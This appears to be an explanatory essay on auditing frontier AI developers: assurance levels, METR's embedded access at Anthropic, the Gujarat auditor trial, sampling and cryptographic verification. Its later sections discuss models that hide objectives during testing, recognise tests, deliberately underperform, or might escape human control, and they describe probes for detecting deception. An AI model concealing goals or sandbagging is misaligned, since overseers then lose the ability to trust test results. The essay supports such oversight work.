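| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a new way to cheat or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

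Suppose a developer claims it tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release and found little. An auditor at AAL-1 would run some tests of its own and read the developer's account. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, look for signs that the developer had published only favourable results, and check records to see whether managers followed the release policy. At AAL-3, it could examine any system or decision it chose and review major decisions, including the release, as the company made them. At AAL-4, it would assume the developer might have hidden a whole model and would search for signs of one.

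The lower two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year and thought higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even if the industry met both recommendations, auditors would still have to assume that the company was not deliberately deceiving them.

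### Audits in practice

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. They usually had a few weeks at most, and sometimes the developer changed the model during testing. One of the few exceptions was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw unredacted material, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Their affiliation could bias them in METR's favor, but AAL-1 is a low grade.

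METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 also seem closest to AAL-1, since Anthropic supplied much of the evidence. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

*Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes the terms under which METR assesses Anthropic. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into each category. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. OpenAI kept more control in 2025, when it had the final say on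 which outside findings went into its system cards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

Embedded evaluators resemble the inspectors that US regulators place in large banks and nuclear plants, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues suggest as one route to the higher levels, but access alone is not enough to reach them. For AAL-2, METR would have to repeat some of Anthropic's tests and base its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself. For AAL-3, it would also need authority to examine anything it considered relevant, and someone other than Anthropic would have to pay. METR's assessment of AI research inside Anthropic, which it finished by November, may come closest to AAL-2 because it drew on much more internal information than the earlier reviews.

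The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. It singled out Anthropic's framework for its commitments to third-party audits.

### Doubts about METR's independence

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some other evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement influential in AI safety.

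Social ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including its estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of the company's research. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access to models is more worrying. METR took no payment for its review of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could still end its access to future models after an unwelcome report. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a legal right of access would.

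### The trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. The experiment was run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had been required since 1996 to hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for the textile plants that made up most of the sample. The low price suggests that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

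The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the other half, which the researchers chose at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

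Near the end of the experiment, engineers repeated readings in both groups. The figures below follow from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the usual system and by five under the new one. Even if auditors under the usual system passed every reading within the limit, they must also have passed about 65% of those above it. A reading within the limit was therefore at most about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one above it (the likelihood ratio), so these third-party certificates were barely more informative than a checklist tick that nobody had verified. Under the new system, the same calculation gives a maximum likelihood ratio of 7.

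Some firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from picking better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off their electricity.

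The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Under the old system, auditors already needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Those rules evidently did little good while hardly anyone checked the readings.

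The regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require a second check of auditors' work.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of fairly similar plants, and 42 audit firms took part in the experiment in its first year. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating it from outside those companies. Many evaluators specialise further. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception, and SecureBio on biology.

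Random assignment of auditors would be the hardest part to copy. If only two organisations can assess a biological risk, drawing lots between them achieves little. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a long time. A regulator could get some of the benefit without a lottery by choosing the auditor itself, so that the developer could not pick a lenient one.

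Central payment would be easier to introduce, and the small market makes it more necessary. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited five developers for equal fees would get 20% from each, exceeding either limit unless it had other business. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best.

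Repeat checks would work for some claims. A second team can rerun a benchmark, much as the engineers in Gujarat measured the same chimney again. But no instrument can measure whether a catastrophic risk is "very low", and nobody can pay auditors for accuracy without an agreed right answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. This would show whether the two auditors agree, but both could make the same mistake.

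A small market could help because auditors may have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that an auditor's incentives can make its reports unreliable and that better incentives can largely fix this. It is much weaker evidence for any particular design for AI audits, and five or ten developers are too few for a similar trial.

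### What a clean sample shows

An auditor can't verify every sentence in a 200-page system card, but it could check a random sample. Suppose it checks 30 claims and finds that all are true. If 10% of the claims were false, the chance of drawing 30 true ones would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This result is therefore fairly strong evidence that fewer than 10% are false. But if 5% were false, the auditor would still get this result 21% of the time.

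| Claims checked, all true | Highest share of false claims still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every false claim it checks. If it recognises only half of them, a clean sample of 30 is consistent with about 19% of all the claims being false. The auditor must also draw the sample itself, because 30 claims picked by the developer would provide almost no evidence about the rest.

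Random sampling is also unlikely to catch a single important falsehood. If one crucial claim out of 200 is false, a sample of 30 has only a 15% chance of including it. Auditors would do better to check every claim that the release decision depends on and sample the rest.

Audits could take a lot of time. An expert at *BMJ Open* needed 87 minutes to check eight items in a manuscript, and verifying one claim about a model may mean repeating an experiment. AI agents like those that ran authors' code for a machine-learning conference could make it practical to audit larger samples, if people check the agents' work.

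### Whether a fine deters false claims

California and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first false safety statement. If the chance of detection and punishment is one in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which is less than 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue above $500 million. It is also less than the estimated cost of the cheapest audit, so a company that considered only these two costs would risk the fine rather than pay an auditor.

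A fine deters a profit-seeking company when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the false statement. If concealing a bad test result avoids a delay that would cost $10 million, and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine must exceed $100 million. Audits make detection more likely, but they can't make up for a fine that is far too small. A $1 million fine would not deter this company even if it were certain to pay it.

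Companies have other reasons to be honest. A false statement can lose them customers and staff, or lead to a lawsuit under older laws with other remedies. OpenAI faces such a lawsuit in California. These consequences may well matter more than the fine, but most of them also depend on someone discovering that the statement was false.

### Proof from hardware and cryptography

For some claims, technology can replace trust in the developer. One method uses a secure processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The developer loads its model into this area, and an evaluator loads a test. The processor runs the test and signs a record containing the score and digital fingerprints of the model and the test. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. Brundage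 and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one exact model without revealing the model. It then computes a proof that this model gets a given score on a given test. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the model. Producing such proofs still takes too much computation to be practical at scale.

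Either method could show that a named test ran on a named model and gave a certain result, but not that the test was the right one. For example, a cryptographic proof would have confirmed o3's score on the easier virology test, but readers would still have wrongly concluded that the model was no better than its predecessor.

Even if a developer can prove one result, it might have run the test ten times and published the most reassuring score, or released a different version of the model. To rule this out, an auditor would need a log of every run and a way to compare the fingerprints of the tested and released models. Secure processors also depend on the integrity of the chip, so an AAL-4 audit would include destroying some chips to look for tampering.

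### What behavioural tests cannot prove

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests that only observe a model's behaviour cannot verify some safety claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would always conceal it during testing, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the objective exists (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it provides no evidence for the claim.

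Real models may make mistakes, so clean results from many varied tests are still some evidence of safety. That evidence is weaker when models can recognise tests, as newer Claude models increasingly seem to.

The argument does not apply to every claim. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough. Seth and Sankarapu also accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or on how badly a model performs under specified conditions.

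Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and compared the access that verification would require with the access evaluators usually get. Among the seven they discuss most closely, California's SB 53 had the widest gap, though that rating depends on how much one thinks the law requires. SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and describe the results honestly, but it doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law even when no outsider can verify the underlying claim. A regulator or customer might then mistake a compliant document for proof that the claim is true.

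Examining a model's internal activity could provide better evidence. A probe is a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in that activity. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, so a deceptive response was at least 95 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91% of the flagged responses would be honest.

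Researchers can test a probe on deception they have deliberately produced, but an auditor may be looking for a kind that nobody has seen. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. The methods also require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have. AAL-2 would provide some of that access, partly so that auditors could check whether models deliberately underperform on tests.

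### Objections to audits

One objection is that audits will turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues share this concern because companies that know exactly what an auditor will measure can improve the measurement without reducing the risk. They would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose the methods. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American public companies, though they admit that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest and too much attention to procedure. The evidence from Gujarat is more encouraging, but inspectors there took new measurements instead of reviewing the auditors' paperwork.

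Developers also worry about leaks. An auditor may see model weights, unreleased research or details of a dangerous biological test, and one who works for several competitors could carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. AI auditors could also work on company premises and computers, with each person seeing only part of the sensitive material. These precedents show that such arrangements can work, but not how often they fail. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and every additional person with access adds some risk.

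Whether audits would delay releases depends on their depth. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks, and METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the model's release. An AAL-2 audit takes months, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and its successor in November. If the company had to wait for a full audit of each model, it would release models much less often. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by examining slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major events as they happen, and monitoring software changes automatically. This seems sensible, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole frontier developer. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

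The objection that audits give false comfort is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its assurance level, what the auditor did not examine, and which changes would make the conclusion out of date. This would help careful readers, but financial auditors also explain the limits of their work, and many people still believe a clean audit rules out fraud. Few customers who hear that an independent auditor approved a model will ask about the audit's assurance level.

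*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to discuss auditing, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Brundage and colleagues largely agree that developers' current claims are too vague. Auditors could still verify narrower claims now, such as that the company ran the tests it describes, that it released the same model it tested, and that managers followed the release policy. Readers would then know that the developer had described its process accurately, but would still need other evidence that the process was good enough.
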